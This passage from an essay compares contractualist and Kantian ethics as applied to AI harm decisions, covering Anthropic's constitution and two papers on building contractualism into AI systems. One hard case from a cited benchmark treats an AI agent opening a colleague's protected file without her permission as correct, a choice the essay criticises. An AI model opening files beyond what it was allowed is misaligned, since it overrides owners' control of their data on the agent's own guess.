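Askell and colleagues also regard harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that someone else freely does with its help. They compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Kant drew a similar line in his essay on lying, but he excused only the person who does what strict duty requires. Telling a stranger which chemicals not to mix isn't a strict duty, so his principle doesn't excuse the company.

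The constitution lists factors for Claude to consider when weighing harm. The three kinds of judge would treat several of them differently.

| Factor in the constitution | Ex ante contractualist | Ex post contractualist | Kantian using the universal law test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Reduces each person's complaint in proportion | Doesn't reduce the victim's complaint | Matters only if it belongs in the maxim |
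| Number of people affected | Doesn't strengthen anybody's complaint | Can matter between equal losses | Has no role |
| Consent of the person at risk | Usually removes the complaint | Usually removes the complaint | Doesn't change whether the maxim can be a law, unless the maxim mentions it |
| Benefit to Anthropic | Counts only as a gain or loss to particular people | Counts only as a gain or loss to particular people | May be part of the end, but doesn't justify the act |

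The document is closest to cost-benefit analysis with some constraints added. Askell and colleagues want potential harms weighed against every kind of benefit, including indirect benefits to the company, taking into account the number of people affected.

The exercise also leaves out the person who may die, because everyone in the imagined crowd has sent a message. Askell and colleagues do want Claude to consider third parties, and harm to others is the reason for refusing a task that one user in a million would abuse. But a contractualist would put the victims in the crowd too and ask how the rule could be justified to them. The person one villain intends to poison has much more to lose than the 999 honest users we naturally worry about insulting.

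When a user's message mentions the intended victim, the constitution protects her without any calculation. Claude should tell a user how to whittle a knife, but not if he adds that he wants to kill his sister with it. The sister is then an identified victim, like the pedestrian in front of the vehicle, and Claude could not justify the answer to her by pointing out that it helps other people who whittle.

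### Bargaining for people who aren't there

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes building contractualism directly into AI systems. It starts from the idea that an AI system should do what everybody affected would agree to after ideal bargaining. Since nobody can hold such negotiations for every decision, the paper proposes substitutes that take less effort. A system might simulate the negotiation, imagine a world in which everybody follows a rule, or apply a rule that people have already agreed on. It should spend more effort when the case is unusual or the stakes are high.

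The contract they have in mind is an agreement among self-interested people who each expect to do better with it than without it. Scanlon's contractualism belongs to a different tradition, and they mention his idea of what nobody can reasonably reject only in a footnote, as another possible goal. They credit Kant with inspiring the method of imagining that everybody follows a rule, but their system would judge the imagined world by some chosen standard, such as how well people do in it, rather than look for a contradiction in the will.

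They measure the value of an agreement with a formula from the economist and mathematician John Nash. It multiplies together the gains that each of the *N* people affected would make, compared with what would happen if they didn't cooperate:

(gain of person 1) × (gain of person 2) × … × (gain of person *N*)

The system should pick the method of reasoning with the highest expected value by this measure, after subtracting a penalty for the resources the method uses. Multiplying the gains favours agreements that share them, because one very small gain makes the product small.

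The fleet case shows how this handles risk. Take the slow rule as what happens without an agreement. Under the original fast rule, every resident expects to gain 2.5 hours a year, so everybody signs. The ten deaths count only through each person's expected loss of 3.5 hours, which makes this an ex ante view. If a tenth of the residents never ride, each non-rider expects to lose 3.5 hours and will not sign. (The bare formula can miss this, since an even number of losses multiplies out to a positive number. Bargaining theorists therefore exclude agreements under which anybody does worse than with no agreement at all.)

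Riders could pay non-riders to agree to the fast rule. At $20 an hour, the rule gains each of the 900,000 riders $50 and loses each of the 100,000 non-riders $70, for a total gain of $38 million. Under Nash's formula, everyone shares this equally, at $38 a person, so each rider would pay $12 a year and each non-rider would receive $108. That is more than the $70 needed to make up for a non-rider's risk, which seems an improvement on the ex ante view discussed earlier. But riders would still pay before anybody dies, so Endörfer's objection applies.

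By contrast, the parties wouldn't agree to let the chatbot answer. The 90 million people who never ask would each want about 70 cents for the risk, or $63 million altogether, but the askers gain only $43 million, so no payment would make everybody better off. Cost-benefit analysis necessarily gives the same result, because when people can make payments, everybody can gain only if the total gain is positive. The difference is that this test requires the payments to actually take place, which is hard to imagine when 90 million strangers are each owed 70 cents.

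Levine and colleagues tested language models with four kinds of prompt. One asked only for a decision, one told the model to follow rules, one told it to simulate bargaining among the people affected, and one told it to choose between rules and bargaining for each case. They developed the prompts on 130 cases, then tested them on 240 cases that AI agents might meet, half of them easy and half hard. In the hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everybody involved. For instance, an agent might have to decide whether to open a colleague's protected file when it can't reach her to ask.

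Following rules took little computation and worked well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Simulated bargaining was almost always right but took the most computation, and letting the model choose fell in between. The smallest of the four models, o4-mini, gained most from being able to choose. But the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, and in the hard cases they defined the correct answer as the one ideal bargaining would produce, so it isn't surprising that models did well when prompted to simulate bargaining. The results show that a model can follow the method and that doing so takes more computation, but not that the method gives morally better answers. The experiments also didn't test how the method deals with a small risk of death.

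The system takes absent people's views into account only if it models them. In the hard cases, the colleague can't answer, and the system infers that she would agree because she stands to gain. That inference may be right about one file. But a rule that lets agents open protected files whenever they think the owner would benefit is harder to accept, because owners would have to rely on the agents' guesses. Scanlon's argument about security applies to files as much as to houses. Levine and colleagues' example of a New Year's party that breaks a 10 p.m. noise limit is stronger, because every affected neighbour has actually agreed.

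### The strongest reason wins

A more recent proposal, *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026), is closer to Scanlon. It uses ASPIC+, a formal system for comparing arguments, to decide whether a household robot or assistant may do something. Each argument represents one person's reason, and the number of reasons on a side makes no difference.

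They ran no experiments but work through one example, in which an assistant is talking to a man's partner and knows that he has secretly smoked a cigarette.

1. The designer enters the facts that nobody disputes. The smoker is the owner of the information, the partner would receive it, and the smoker hasn't consented.
2. Each person gives the information a weight for each value it affects. Reasons with a weight below 2 drop out. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3 and the partner's autonomy has a weight of 2.
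3. The system builds an argument from each reason that remains. The smoker's privacy supports keeping quiet, and the partner's autonomy supports telling.
4. Since 3 is greater than 2, the assistant doesn't tell.

In another of their examples, a vehicle must either run over a pedestrian or scratch its own paint. The pedestrian's reason is far stronger than the owner's, so the vehicle turns. This is a very simple form of Scanlon's early view, and it has the same trouble accounting for how many people are harmed. If a vehicle must hit either one person or five and every reason has the same weight, the arguments defeat one another and the system reaches no verdict.

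Scanlon's theory applies to principles, but this system evaluates one action at a time. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues use general values to keep people's reasons from being too idiosyncratic, but they acknowledge that the framework leaves out the cumulative effect of a series of actions. This is a serious gap for the fleet. The system also doesn't represent probabilities, so a designer who wanted to account for a resident's 1 in 1 trillion risk from one trip would have to express it as a weight.

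If she gave it the weight of a death, the system would forbid every trip. If she reduced the weight in proportion to the risk, it would fall below the cutoff of 2 and be excluded before the comparison, so the system would approve all 10 million trips one by one. Threshold views had the same problem with counting trips, and a principle was supposed to avoid it.

Absent people also depend entirely on the designer. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers will usually set the weights or have the system infer them from context, and they warn that people who set their own weights could exaggerate them to win. Someone who may be poisoned next year by a stranger using a chatbot can't set any weights. Unless the designer lists her among the people affected, the system has no argument on her side to compare.
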